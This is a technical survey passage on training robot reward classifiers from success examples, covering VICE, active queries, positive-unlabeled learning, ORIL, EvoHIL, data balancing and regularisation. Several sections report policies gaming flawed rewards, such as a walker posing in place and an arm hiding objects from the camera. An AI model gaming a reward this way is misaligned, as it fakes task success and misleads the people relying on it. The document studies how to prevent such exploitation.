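VICE used 1,000 rounds of 10,000 steps on the ant and pushing tasks, which would take a real robot more than 11 days at ten steps a second. Singh and colleagues made the method practical for real robots by drawing failures from the whole replay buffer, including older experience. They also removed the need to record an action with each success example, so photographs are enough. The algorithm fills in the missing action by sampling one from the current policy.

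Their other addition was *active queries*. At fixed intervals, the software selects the highest-scoring state since the last query, and a person labels whether it is a success. They call this reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ), or VICE-RAQ when combined with VICE.

A common alternative in active learning is to request a label for the most uncertain state, whose score is nearest 0.5. Singh and colleagues found that this didn't work very well. Suppose the plug robot has recently visited three states: the plug in mid-air (score 0.03), the plug half hidden behind the gripper (0.50), and the plug beside the socket under the shadow (0.98). Labeling the half-hidden plug would reduce the classifier's uncertainty most, but the policy is heading for the shadow, and only a label for that state would expose the false reward spike.

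High-scoring states are also more likely to be real successes, which are rarer and more valuable as training examples than failures. But under this rule, if the robot inserts the plug in an unfamiliar way and the classifier gives the result a low score, the software will never request a label for it.

RAQ alone adds the queried state to the training set whether the answer is "yes" or "no". In VICE-RAQ, only a "yes" adds a new example, because every visited state already counts as a failure. The confirmed success also stays in the replay buffer as a failure, but this does little harm if each training batch contains equal numbers of successes and buffer states. With at most 105 success images and 6,200 buffer states, as in the mug-pushing task below, the algorithm would draw each success image at least 59 times as often as each buffer state.

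#### Results on real robots

Singh and colleagues provided 80 success images for each of their three real tasks and tested each trained policy ten times:

| | Pushing a mug | Draping a cloth | Shelving a book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 1.5 hours | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| Steps | 6,200 | 25,000 | 19,000 |
| Queries | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Naive classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VICE | 0% | 100% | 60% |
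| RAQ | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| VICE-RAQ | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The person labelled fewer than one in 200 of the states the robot visited. VICE and RAQ each failed completely on one task where the other had some success, so the two sources of labels seem to complement each other. VICE gives the classifier thousands of failures, while the queries add confirmed successes beyond the original 80 images.

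Ten trials leave some uncertainty, because a policy with a true success rate of 74% would succeed ten times in a row about 5% of the time. Results also vary between training runs. In simulation, Singh and colleagues ran each method five times on each of three tasks, starting from only ten success images. VICE and RAQ often succeeded in some runs and failed in others, while VICE-RAQ was more consistent and came close to a 100% success rate at opening a door. All the simulated results depended on tuning the classifier, including whether to use mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels.

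### When the policy's successes count as failures

VICE labels a policy's successes as failures, but this need not ruin the reward. Suppose a plain classifier trains on equal numbers of success examples and policy frames, and a share q of the policy frames are successes that look just like the examples. The ideal score for a success is then 1/(1 + q), which falls from 1 when the policy never succeeds to 0.5 when it always does. Actual failures still score 0, so the policy still gets more reward for succeeding.

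A real classifier can do worse if it starts relying on spurious features, because it may then score the policy's successes as low as its failures.

Even the ideal classifier can penalise a good policy for favouring one kind of success. Suppose the examples show a book equally often in each of two slots, and a policy always shelves the book but uses the left slot 90% of the time. The classifier then gives the left slot a score of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or 0.36, and the right slot 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 0.83. This reward pushes the robot towards the right slot, although the two slots are equally correct.

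*Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) traces this problem to missing information about how often the person who collected the success examples visited each state. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a state is a success depends on both that frequency and how often the state appears among the examples, but the examples show only the latter. VICE implicitly assumes that the person visits each state as often as the robot does. If a person usually tidies objects onto a shelf at eye level while the robot mostly encounters shelves near the floor, VICE will wrongly rate the eye-level shelf as better.

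#### Testing the objection

In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) measured how much harm is done by labelling an agent's successes as failures. They trained agents to follow written instructions in a grid world, such as "go to the yellow key", with a discriminator that judged whole episodes. In one version, they used the true reward only to remove the agent's successful episodes from the discriminator's failure examples. This cut the experience needed for training by at least a factor of ten. Ordinary GAIL could not solve any of the four levels.

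This is strong evidence that the mislabelling matters for discriminators, but a real robot has no true reward with which to filter its data. Żołna and colleagues instead pair each episode with a wrong instruction. An agent that went to the yellow key has almost certainly failed to "pick up a box", so the pair can safely be used as a failure example. The plug robot has only one instruction, so it cannot use this method.

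They also describe AGILE, an earlier method that leaves the highest-scoring states out of the failure examples, assuming they are probably successes. Singh and colleagues query the same states because they may be false positives. Either assumption could be right, since a real insertion and a reward spike can each score 0.98. If the plug robot used AGILE's rule, it might leave the frames beside the socket out of the failure examples and so preserve the spike.

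### Treating the policy's data as a mixture

In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil instead treat the policy's data as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. *Positive-unlabeled learning* is a general technique for training a classifier from such a mixture and a set of known positives.

Let η be the share of successes in the mixture, also known as the *class prior*. If the failures had labels, the classifier would minimise

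η × (loss on successes labelled "success") + (1 − η) × (loss on failures labelled "failure").

The second term is unknown because nobody has picked out the failures. But if every frame in the mixture had the label "failure", the average loss would be

loss on mixture = η × (loss on successes labelled "failure") + (1 − η) × (loss on failures labelled "failure").

The known success examples provide an estimate of the first term on the right. Subtracting it from both sides leaves the missing term:

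(1 − η) × (loss on failures) = (loss on mixture) − η × (loss on successes labelled "failure").

For example, suppose 30 of the policy's 100 frames are successes, and the classifier gives 0.9 to every success and 0.2 to every failure. If all 100 frames are labeled "failure", each success has a loss of 2.30 and each failure has a loss of 0.22. The average loss is 0.3 × 2.30 + 0.7 × 0.22, or about 0.85. Subtracting 0.3 × 2.30 leaves about 0.16, the contribution of the 70 failures, so giving the policy's successes a high score no longer increases the loss.

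#### The non-negative correction

A flexible network can exploit the subtraction by memorising the success examples and scoring them extremely close to 1, which makes the subtracted term very large. If every success example scores 0.9999, each one's loss under the label "failure" is 9.2. With η = 0.5 and a loss of 0.22 on the mixture, the estimated loss on failures is 0.22 − 4.6, or about −4.4. Training would keep pushing this estimate down, even though a real cross-entropy loss cannot be negative.

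Xu and Denil therefore adopt a correction from earlier work that replaces the estimate with −β whenever it falls below −β. The small allowance β ≥ 0 accounts for random variation between training batches. In practice, when the estimate falls too low, the algorithm takes a step that raises it.

The correction also makes memorisation less useful. With β = 0, the estimate stays at or above zero only if the loss on the mixture is at least η times the loss on the success examples. So a classifier that is very confident about the examples must also give high scores to some of the policy's frames. The condition holds if a fraction of about η of the policy's frames score as highly as the examples.

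#### Choosing the class prior

The value of η should rise as the policy improves, but Xu and Denil keep it fixed during training and find a good value by trial and error. Their choices ranged from 0.25 to 0.7, depending on the task and method. On a lifting task, a low value led the discriminator to classify everything as failure, and a high value led it to classify everything as success. Setting η to 0.5 produced the best policy.

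A fixed η is risky early in training. With η = 0.5 and a policy that has never succeeded, the loss pushes the classifier to treat about half of the policy's frames as successes. Xu and Denil note that the method does not determine which frames these are. For the plug robot, they are probably the frames that look most like an insertion, including those with the plug beside the socket. Positive-unlabeled learning could therefore create a false positive that VICE would have removed.

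#### Results for imitation

Xu and Denil first applied the method to GAIL in simulation, on a two-legged walker and a robot arm that had to lift a toy banana or stack one cube on another. They used 50 expert demonstrations for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking, and ran each method five times. The discriminators saw only camera images, while the policies had access to the exact positions of the objects.

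All the methods learned to walk almost as well as the expert. GAIL failed at lifting without random changes to the images. Those changes helped, but the positive-unlabeled version learned faster and nearly matched the expert. The positive-unlabeled version also beat GAIL at stacking by a wide margin, though it didn't reach the best possible performance.

To find out why, Xu and Denil tested the lifting-task discriminators on demonstrations held out of training. Ordinary GAIL's discriminator kept recognising its training demonstrations but increasingly classified the held-out ones as failures. The positive-unlabeled discriminator recognised both sets throughout. Both discriminators rejected a separate set of known failures.

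As the policy improved, the positive-unlabeled discriminator also classified more of the policy's frames as successes, and their share ended near the chosen η. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the loss pushes that share towards η.

### A gate for reward delusions

Xu and Denil also use the method to address reward delusions, which are overestimated rewards far from a model's labelled data. They train an ordinary reward model r on labelled states and add a discriminator D that estimates where the model is reliable. The reward becomes r(s) if D(s) > 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

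In this second use, a "positive" is any state where the reward model is reliable, whether or not that state is a success. The labelled states serve as the known positives because the developer can check the model's error on them. The states the policy visits are the unlabelled mixture. Many of those from early in training may resemble the labelled data, but later ones may not.

The labelled data came from policies at every stage of training, from random behaviour to expert performance, with the true reward attached. There were again 50 trajectories for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking. Even so, policies trained without a gate found errors in all three tasks:

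- The walker struck a walking pose and stood still.
- In the lifting task, the arm dropped the banana but kept its high reward because the gripper was outside the camera's view.
- In the stacking task, the arm blocked the camera's view of the objects.

The gate cut off the reward in each case. On lifting, the policy trained with the gate did about as well as one trained on the true reward, while the other methods did worse. On stacking, it reached the best possible performance. On the walking task, an ensemble that used the lowest of its models' predictions did better than a single model at first, but the policy trained with it soon deteriorated because none of the models was reliable in the new states.

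Xu and Denil also tried a gate whose discriminator treated all of the policy's states as unreliable, which is equivalent to VICE's labelling. On stacking, the policy improved at first, then got worse. On lifting, rewards were too low with this gate and too high without a gate.

When the researchers changed the shape of the other objects on the table, the discriminator could have used that difference to separate the two sets of data and ignored the banana. The gated policy still did almost as well as possible on lifting. But the gate detects only unfamiliar states, and the plug beside the socket looks much like a labelled insertion, so the gate might well let its false reward through.

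### ORIL: learning from stored data

A policy that learns only from stored experience can't produce new failures for the classifier. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) applies positive-unlabeled learning to this situation. Its method, ORIL, learns a reward model from a few demonstrations and a large archive of unlabeled episodes, scores the whole archive with that model, and then trains a policy on the scored data.

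The ORIL experiments used four simulated block-handling tasks, each with 8,000 episodes, of which about a quarter were successful. Between 161 and 298 of the successes served as demonstrations. The rest stayed in the archive without labels, so treating the whole archive as failures would mislabel many successes. The reward model trained on only half of the archive because models give overconfident scores to episodes they have memorised.

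The table shows the average return for two of the tasks. Policies got a reward of 1 for each of the 400 steps on which the task was solved.

| Source of the reward | Sliding | Stacking a banana |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 312 | 300 |
| Positive-unlabeled learning | 214 | 257 |
| TRAIL | 224 | 178 |
| Classifier that treats the archive as failures | 173 | 232 |
| Fixed reward: 1 for demonstrations, 0 for the archive | 58 | 208 |

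Positive-unlabeled learning beat ordinary failure labels on both tasks, even though η was fixed at 0.5 for every task. A classifier trained to treat the archive as failures still did better than giving every archived step a reward of zero, probably because its errors were less extreme. Żołna and colleagues randomly altered the images to limit how much the classifier could memorise the data.

ORIL's policy is also less able to find false reward spikes than one that trains on a robot, because it learns mainly by copying stored actions that look better than its own current choice, which keeps it close to the stored behaviour. These results are better evidence about mislabelled successes than about exploitation.

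### Labels, experience and stability

*Physical AI* (2026), a recent survey, distinguishes methods that learn rewards from examples by how they collect labels and how they respond to changes in the policy. The methods above differ greatly in both respects:

| Method | Supplied by people for each task | Experience | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL's frozen classifier | About 1,200 labelled frames, plus demonstrations and corrections | Usually under 2.5 hours on a real robot | Misses failures that nobody recorded |
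| VICE | 500 to 10,000 success examples | 750,000 to 10 million simulated steps | Labels the policy's successes as failures |
| VICE-RAQ | 80 success images and 25 to 75 answers | 6,200 to 25,000 steps on a real robot | Needs a person during training |
| Positive-unlabeled imitation | 50 to 200 demonstrations | Over 10 million simulated steps for stacking | Needs a suitable η |
| ORIL | 161 to 298 demonstrations | 8,000 stored episodes | Needs a large, varied archive |

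The choice of failures is not the main reason the methods need different amounts of experience. VICE-RAQ, for example, needs far fewer steps than the original VICE largely because it reuses old experience. Some of the label counts also leave out work such as tuning η, which requires a developer to train several policies and find out which one really succeeds.

Retraining also changes the reward while the policy is learning from it. VICE-RAQ recalculates the reward each time it draws a step from the replay buffer, so a stored visit to a spike no longer earns a high reward once the classifier has corrected the error. But the Q-function then has to keep relearning values it had already estimated. The classifier can also improve too quickly. *Self-Improving Robots* points out that telling the policy's states from the goal is easier than reaching the goal, especially early in training, so the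 classifier may soon give almost no reward to anything the robot does.

Hu, Rovinsky and colleagues (2023) met these problems in *REBOOT*, where they used VICE to teach a real four-fingered hand to turn objects, with 400 success images per task. They say such methods are often unstable, and they found strong regularisation of the classifier essential. They also reused experience from earlier tasks. A classifier for the new task would have given almost all of that experience a negligible reward, so they kept the rewards that each earlier task's own classifier had assigned. On one object, the hand reached an 80% success rate in about half the time it took without the earlier experience.

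Success examples may not be enough for harder tasks. Eysenbach and colleagues gave VICE, Xu and Denil's method and ORIL 200 success states for each of seven simulated manipulation tasks, with no demonstrations or queries. All three could solve a simple reaching task, but none made any progress on tasks such as hammering a nail or picking an object from a bin. Eysenbach and colleagues' own method, which learns to predict future success without a separate reward model, solved many of the harder tasks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Xu and Denil's method and ORIL, which were designed for full demonstrations.

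## Balancing classes, groups and near-misses

Retraining on the policy's own states adds failures to the training data, but the developer must still decide how much weight to give each frame. The plug robot's operator might have five failures for every success, most of the successes recorded under one lamp, and few near-misses, where the plug ends up beside the socket. Giving successes and failures equal weight doesn't correct the lighting imbalance or the shortage of near-misses.

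### Class balance

*Class balance* gives successes and failures equal influence on training. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* compares three ways to achieve it. For HIL-SERL's typical 200 success frames and 1,000 failure frames, they work as follows:

- *Subsetting* discards 800 random failures before training starts.
- *Upsampling* keeps every frame but draws batches that are, on average, half successes, so each success appears five times as often as each failure.
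- *Upweighting* multiplies the loss on every success by 5, the ratio of failures to successes. The loss on a frame becomes −[5y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

Upsampling successes fivefold gives the same loss on average as upweighting them fivefold. Both multiply the ideal classifier's odds of success, p/(1 − p), by five. This adds log 5, or about 1.6, to every logit, so a frame that would have scored 0.5 scores 0.83. The higher scores help when a classifier misses rare successes, but a reward classifier's false positives usually do more harm than its false negatives.

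Long training can also undo the benefit. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* found that worst-group accuracy under upsampling and upweighting collapsed on CelebA and on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The paper attributes this to overfitting, because the network trains repeatedly on the few examples of the rarest group.

Subsetting did better on CelebA but worse on Waterbirds, where the larger class (landbirds) contains a small group photographed against water. Discarding landbirds at random made that group even smaller. The plug data would have the same problem. If 20 of the 1,000 failures show the shadow over the socket, a random subset of 200 contains only about four of them, and the classifier needs those frames to learn that the shadow alone doesn't mean success. A mixture of the methods, which discards part of the larger class and upsamples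 the smaller one, beat all three on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

Surplus failures can be useful. In *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, Hackstein and Bender (2025) point out that if all the successes share a feature by chance, about half of the failures will probably have it too, which shows that it is uninformative. They tested a stronger correlation on medical images, using the hospital of origin as a spurious feature present in 90% of the 100 positive images and 10% of the negatives. With balanced batches in every run, accuracy averaged over the groups was lowest with equal numbers of positives and negatives, rose with a moderate surplus of negatives, then fell at 30 negatives per positive.

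### Correcting for the success rate

Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of successes and wrongly accepts 2% of failures. On a test set with 1,000 of each, it accepts 950 successes and 20 failures, so its *precision*, the share of accepted examples that are successes, is 98%. Early in policy training, perhaps only 1% of states are successes. Out of 10,000 such states, the classifier accepts 95 of the 100 successes and 198 of the 9,900 failures, so its precision is 32%.

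If the developer knows the new success rate, Bayes' rule gives a correction:

corrected logit = z + log[π/(1 − π)] − log[π₀/(1 − π₀)]

Here π₀ is the success rate in the training data, after any weighting, and π is the rate where the classifier will be used. If π₀ is 50% and π is 1%, the correction adds log(1/99), or about −4.6, to every logit. A score of 0.98 becomes 0.33, and a threshold of 0.5 on the corrected score equals a threshold of 0.99 on the original. The correction shrinks as the policy improves and reaches zero when half of the states are successes.

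The correction subtracts the same amount from every logit, so it moves the threshold without changing the ranking, and the classifier still relies on the spurious feature. If a real insertion and the plug under the shadow both score 0.98 before the correction, both score 0.33 after it, and no threshold can separate them.

The correction also assumes that failures become more common but look the same as before, which is no longer true when a policy exploits the classifier. The 2% false-positive rate applies to the operator's failures. If a policy has learned to hold the plug under the shadow, nearly all of its failures may be false positives.

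### Group balance

*Group balance* equalises the combinations of label and nuisance feature, such as success in morning light. Suppose the operator has 200 successes and 200 failures, recorded in two kinds of light:

| | Morning light | Afternoon light |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 180 | 20 |
| Failures | 20 | 180 |

The classes are balanced, but a classifier that looks only at the light gets 90% of the frames right. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, give the weight that removes this correlation. For each cell, it is the share of frames with that label times the share with that light, divided by the cell's actual share. The common cells get 0.5 × 0.5/0.45 = 0.56 and the rare ones get 0.5 × 0.5/0.05 = 5:

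| | Morning light | Afternoon light |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 180 × 0.56 = 100 | 20 × 5 = 100 |
| Failures | 20 × 5 = 100 | 180 × 0.56 = 100 |

The light now predicts the label no better than a coin flip. Keeping 20 frames from each cell would have the same effect but would discard 320 of the 400 frames.

Schrouff and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a strip of red or blue noise whose colour was strongly correlated with the label. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 38% to 84% on data without the correlation. The noise colour could be read almost perfectly from the network's last hidden layer before balancing, but attempts to read it afterwards did no better than chance.

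Weighting makes the results depend heavily on a few frames. The 400 weighted frames above carry about as much information as 144 equally weighted ones, by the standard formula (Σw)²/Σw². In *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual weights don't account for this loss of precision. They optimise the weights together with the model, which improved the model's performance on new data. With 20 frames in a rare cell, possibly all from one or two attempts, the best weight may well be below 5.

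#### How well simple balancing works

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compares simple balancing with more elaborate methods on CelebA, Waterbirds, CivilComments and the sentence-pair dataset MultiNLI. One of the elaborate methods, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), keeps shifting weight to whichever group has the highest loss.

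| Method | Uses group labels in training | Average worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 73.5% |
| Class balance by subsetting | No | 69.6% |
| Class balance by resampling | No | 76.2% |
| Group balance by subsetting | Yes | 78.8% |
| Group balance by resampling | Yes | 78.4% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% |

Group DRO's lead came mostly from MultiNLI. Group labels mattered even more for choosing between trained models than for training them. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, the final worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. An operator who can label the lighting in only a few frames should therefore put them in the validation set.

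More recent work explains some of these gains. In *last-layer retraining*, a developer trains a network normally, then refits only its final layer on held-out data. Earlier researchers had found that this improved worst-group accuracy even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) varied the size of the minority groups in both sets from 5% to 100% of the majority groups' size. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. On MultiNLI, however, accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

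This suggests a simple way to repair a success classifier with a small head on a pretrained encoder. The operator can record a modest set of frames that covers every cell and refit only the head. This works only if the encoder represents both the plug and the shadow.

Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsetting before reweighting, because it is faster and holds up better in long training. For last-layer retraining, however, *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) finds that subsetting the larger class to the size of the smaller one leads to more errors than weighting the loss, and that the gap grows as the number of parameters rises relative to the number of examples. These results are compatible because a whole network can memorise a few heavily weighted images, while a final layer has less room to do so and loses more when data are discarded. A small head trained on a few hundred frames is closer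 to last-layer retraining, which favours weighting.

#### Balancing the wrong groups

Balancing two groups may not help even when a classifier is more accurate for one than the other. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) starts with a chest X-ray classifier that was more accurate for one sex. Balancing the data by sex hadn't helped, because the classifier was relying on chest drains and heart-monitor wires, which were not equally common in men and women.

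They recreated this situation in four datasets, where a spurious feature agreed with the label in 95% of one subgroup and 80% of another. Balancing by subgroup performed worse on unbiased data than ordinary training in 10 of 16 experiments. Balancing by label and spurious feature together improved performance on unbiased data and narrowed the accuracy gap between the subgroups. Balancing by random groups was generally harmful. Splitting the right groups more finely made little difference, and balancing still beat ordinary training when many group labels were wrong.

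Alloula and colleagues explain the pattern by how close the best weighting of the chosen groups could bring the training data to an unbiased set. Suppose the plug robot's classifier does worse on frames from the left camera than on frames from the right. If the shadow accompanies success in both cameras' frames, weighting the cameras equally does not remove that correlation.

Balancing the right groups may not be enough. Schrouff and colleagues added another nuisance feature, a green cross whose position was also correlated with the label, but balanced only the noise colour. Worst-group accuracy was 56%. In another test, the noise colour depended on both the digit and the nuisance factor, so it still carried information about the label after balancing, and worst-group accuracy was zero. A similar failure could occur in the plug task if an inserted plug reflects the lamp differently from a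 loose one.

### Balancing without group labels

Nobody labels the lighting, shadows and cable positions in every frame, and the operator may not know which of them matters. Several methods therefore use a classifier's mistakes to find the rare groups. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) explains why this works. Suppose a classifier follows the shadow 95% of the time, and the shadow indicates the wrong label in 5% of frames. The classifier misclassifies 95% of these exceptions but only 5% of the other frames. By Bayes' rule, the exceptions make up half of its errors, ten times their share of the data.

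Automatic feature reweighting, one of the methods Hill and colleagues examine, uses this when it refits the last layer. It weights each held-out frame in proportion to exp(−γp̂), where p̂ is the original classifier's probability for the correct label, and applies a further factor to balance the classes. With γ = 4, a failure under the shadow that scored 0.98 (p̂ = 0.02) gets about 47 times the weight of a failure that scored 0.02 (p̂ = 0.98). Hill and colleagues conclude that the method works because it implicitly balances the groups.

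Even fairly crude detection can help. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) looks for exceptions by measuring how sensitive the trained network is to changes in each image. It flagged about twice as many images as there were real exceptions in Waterbirds, yet retraining with the inferred groups raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, while the larger groups lost only one or two points. This was a single run on a single dataset. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) weights each image by how much it helps on a small set with group labels, and finds that not every image in a rare group needs extra weight.

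Hackstein and Bender create the missing examples instead. An image-editing model changes a training image just enough to flip the classifier's output, and an expert labels the result. For the plug robot, the editor might darken the socket in a failure frame until the classifier outputs "success". The operator would label the edited frame a failure, and it would go into the training set. Nobody has to list the spurious features in advance. In a smile-recognition task with 100 positive and 1,000 negative images, the method reached an F1 score of 89.6%, compared with 77.6% for balanced batches alone. With more data, the advantage sometimes disappeared. The experiments used classifiers trained on better data in place of the expert, so they don't show how well people would label the edited images.

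Reweighting cannot help when a cell is empty, because there are no frames to weight. Methods that rely on the classifier's errors also fail, since a classifier that follows the shadow makes no errors if the shadow always matches the label. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that if the spurious correlation does not vary between recording conditions, even unlimited data may not determine which feature is the real one. The operator then has to record new frames that break the correlation.

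### Near-miss balance

For the plug robot, the nearly empty cell is "failure with the shadow over the socket". Frames of the plug beside the socket would fill it. These frames are *hard negatives*, failures that look much like successes.

The number of near-misses in the training set affects both training and testing. Suppose 10 of 1,000 failure frames are near-misses, with the plug beside the socket, and the classifier gives these 0.98 and the other failures 0.02. The average loss on failures is 0.06 and the false-positive rate is 1%, so the classifier looks excellent. If 300 of the 1,000 failures were near-misses, the same classifier would have an average loss of 1.19 and a false-positive rate of 30%. The higher loss would push training strongly toward a feature other than the shadow. The training set still needs some easy failures, because an untrained policy spends much of its time with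 the plug in mid-air.

Near-misses also need to be balanced across groups, because recording them in a separate session can confound lighting with failure. Recording a few successes in that session prevents this.

*PAKT* deliberately includes near-misses among its 3,000 failure frames per task and gives the reward for any score above 0.85. According to the paper, the near-misses reduce false positives and make the reward considerably more reliable.

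The trained policies succeeded in 98% to 100% of trials on four assembly tasks, but the experiments do not isolate the effect of the near-misses, because every run included them. The experiments instead compare robot controllers and devices for guiding the robot. The HIL-SERL baseline, trained under the same protocol, succeeded in 85% to 100% of trials, so the better results come from the controller and the guidance. A direct test would replace the near-misses with the same number of easy failures and compare the policies. Robometer, a pretrained reward model for robots, also combines a balanced loss with added failure data.

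### False successes in the training data

Balancing assumes the labels are correct, but near-misses are the frames most likely to be mislabeled, especially if software assigns the labels. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, studied this with a simulated two-armed robot that either passed a cube between its arms or inserted a peg. A simple check of the robot's joint data flagged some episodes as successes, and the simulator's record of object positions showed which of those had really succeeded.

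Of the 500 flagged episodes Bedi kept per task, 47.6% were false successes in the cube task and 31.8% in the peg task. Bedi deliberately shifted the objects and varied their friction to cause failures, so these rates are not estimates for real datasets, but they show how badly a loose check can contaminate the success class. Upweighting the successes would also upweight the wrong labels. Methods that give extra weight to misclassified frames risk the same problem, because mislabelled frames and rare but correctly labelled ones can both look like errors.

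Bedi then trained detectors to find the false successes, using either joint velocities or three measurements from the final camera image (the object's horizontal and vertical position and its visible area):

| Task | False successes found from joint data | False successes found from the image |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a cube | 97% | 99% |
| Inserting a peg | 65% | 94% |

The joint-data results are optimistic. The simulated sensors had no noise, and some of the velocity differences that separated the two kinds of episode were around one part in a thousand, which real sensors would probably miss. The scripted controller also knew the peg's true position, so its movements revealed some of the failures. The study covers two tasks with one random seed, but it supports checking insertion labels with a camera, even when the robot's own data indicate success.

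### EvoHIL: updating from human confirmations

Lighting and backgrounds also change after the operator has balanced the data. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHIL*, extend HIL-SERL with a classifier that keeps learning from an operator who confirms successes during policy training:

1. The robot gets a reward when the operator confirms a success or when the classifier's score exceeds 0.95 for two frames in a row.
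2. A confirmed frame enters the classifier's data as a success. Every other frame enters as a provisional failure, even if the classifier gave it a reward.
3. A new version of the classifier trains on five failures for every success, with a penalty for moving its logits away from those of the original classifier.
4. The software tests the new version on a held-out quarter of the data. It accepts the version only if its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, exceeds 0.92.
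5. If the new version passes, the weights in use move 10% of the way towards the new ones.

The labelling rule prevents the classifier from confirming its own mistakes. If it rewards the plug under the shadow, that frame becomes a training example of failure unless the operator wrongly confirms it. The gradual update keeps the reward from changing abruptly. If each newly trained version had the same weights, the classifier in use would need 22 accepted updates to move 90% of the way to them. Unlike VICE-RAQ, EvoHIL does not recalculate old rewards, so a false reward already in the replay buffer stays there.

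A classifier can pass the acceptance test and still have low precision when successes are rare. The classifier with a 95% true positive rate and a 2% false positive rate has a balanced accuracy of 0.965 and would pass easily, but its precision in that setting is 32%.

#### Results after scene changes

Zhang and colleagues changed the scene twice during training on each of two tasks and compared the updated classifier with a static one. They measured balanced accuracy against the operator's confirmations:

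| Task | Training steps | Updated classifier at the end | Static classifier at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing candy | 40,000 | about 96% | about 46% |
| Stowing a medicine box | 100,000 | about 91% | about 40% |

The static classifier's agreement ended up below the 50% that guessing would score. The updated classifier's agreement also fell after each change, to about 65% at one point in the stowing task, but then recovered.

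These figures measure agreement with the operator's confirmations, not true success. If the robot succeeded but the operator did not confirm it, a classifier that correctly recognised the success would be marked wrong. Positive-unlabeled learning would treat the unconfirmed frames as a mixture of successes and failures, whereas EvoHIL accepts more false negatives to limit false positives. Each comparison also comes from a single training run, and the test frames came from the same accumulated data used to train the updated classifier.

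Missing confirmations do little harm to the ranking if they are equally common everywhere. The probability of a confirmation is the probability of success times the probability that the operator confirms it. If the operator confirms 80% of successes in every condition, the ideal scores for successes are all lower by the same factor. But if the operator confirms 90% of them in daylight and 50% under the lamp, this creates a new correlation between lighting and label, and the classifier learns to give lower scores to insertions under the lamp.

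Task success is a better test of whether the updates helped. Under changed lighting, the complete system succeeded in 93% of candy-pushing trials and 73% of stowing trials, compared with 70% and 47% without the classifier updates. Each figure describes one selected policy, so variation between training runs could explain part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues also did not count how often the policies reached false positives, so the comparison tests adaptation to new lighting rather than resistance to exploitation.

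## Regularisation and limits on capacity

EvoHIL's penalty for moving a classifier's logits away from their original values is a form of *regularisation*, a constraint on training that favours some ways of fitting the data over others. Most other regularisers limit how confident a classifier becomes or how steeply its output changes. They require no knowledge of the task, so a developer can add one to almost any reward classifier.

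The earlier example with two labelled frames shows how regularisers affect the reward. One frame is a failure at x = −1 and the other is a success at x = 1. The logit is wx, and ordinary training keeps raising w. The table gives the best w under several regularisers, each explained below.

| Training method | Weight w | Score at x = 1 | Score at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, stopped at w = 5 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.999999998 |
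| Mixup with α = 1 | 3.5 | 0.97 | 0.9999993 |
| Label smoothing at 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.95 | 0.99999 |
| Weight decay with λ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.84 | 0.999 |
| Slope of the logit limited to 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.98 |

Every regulariser stops the weight from growing, but the unseen state at x = 4 still scores higher than the real success.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing makes the training targets less extreme. With m classes and a strength of ε, the target y becomes

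y′ = (1 − ε)y + ε/m.

For a success classifier with ε = 0.1, the targets 1 and 0 become 0.95 and 0.05. The loss on a success frame is then lowest at p = 0.95, or a logit of log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9. Larger logits now increase the loss. In the two-frame example, raising w from 2.9 to 5 increases it from 0.20 to 0.26.

This cap holds only at the training frames. At x = 4, where there is no target, the logit is four times as large, about 11.8. Smoothing therefore lowers the reward at recorded successes but may not lower it at a false spike.

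Label smoothing can also conflict with a high threshold. With smoothing of 0.1, a perfectly fitted classifier would give a success a score of exactly 0.95, which is EvoHIL's threshold. Many real insertions would score below it, while a state like x = 4 would score well above it.

### Mixup

Mixup trains the classifier on blends of two examples and their labels:

s̃ = λsᵢ + (1 − λ)sⱼ and ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

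The software draws λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution. With α = 1, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and a larger α makes values near 0.5 more likely. If λ = 0.7, an insertion frame and a mid-air frame combine into a double exposure with the label 0.7. The classifier has to learn a gradual slope between the two frames rather than an abrupt jump.

Singh and colleagues added mixup to VICE-RAQ to make the reward change gradually, because a reward with a hard boundary gives the policy as little guidance as a sparse one. In simulation with α = 1, mixup greatly improved performance at opening a door and picking up a ball, but slightly reduced it at pushing a mug. Better guidance probably explains the gains, since a correct but sparse reward also failed in most runs of the first two tasks. The tests did not measure false positives.

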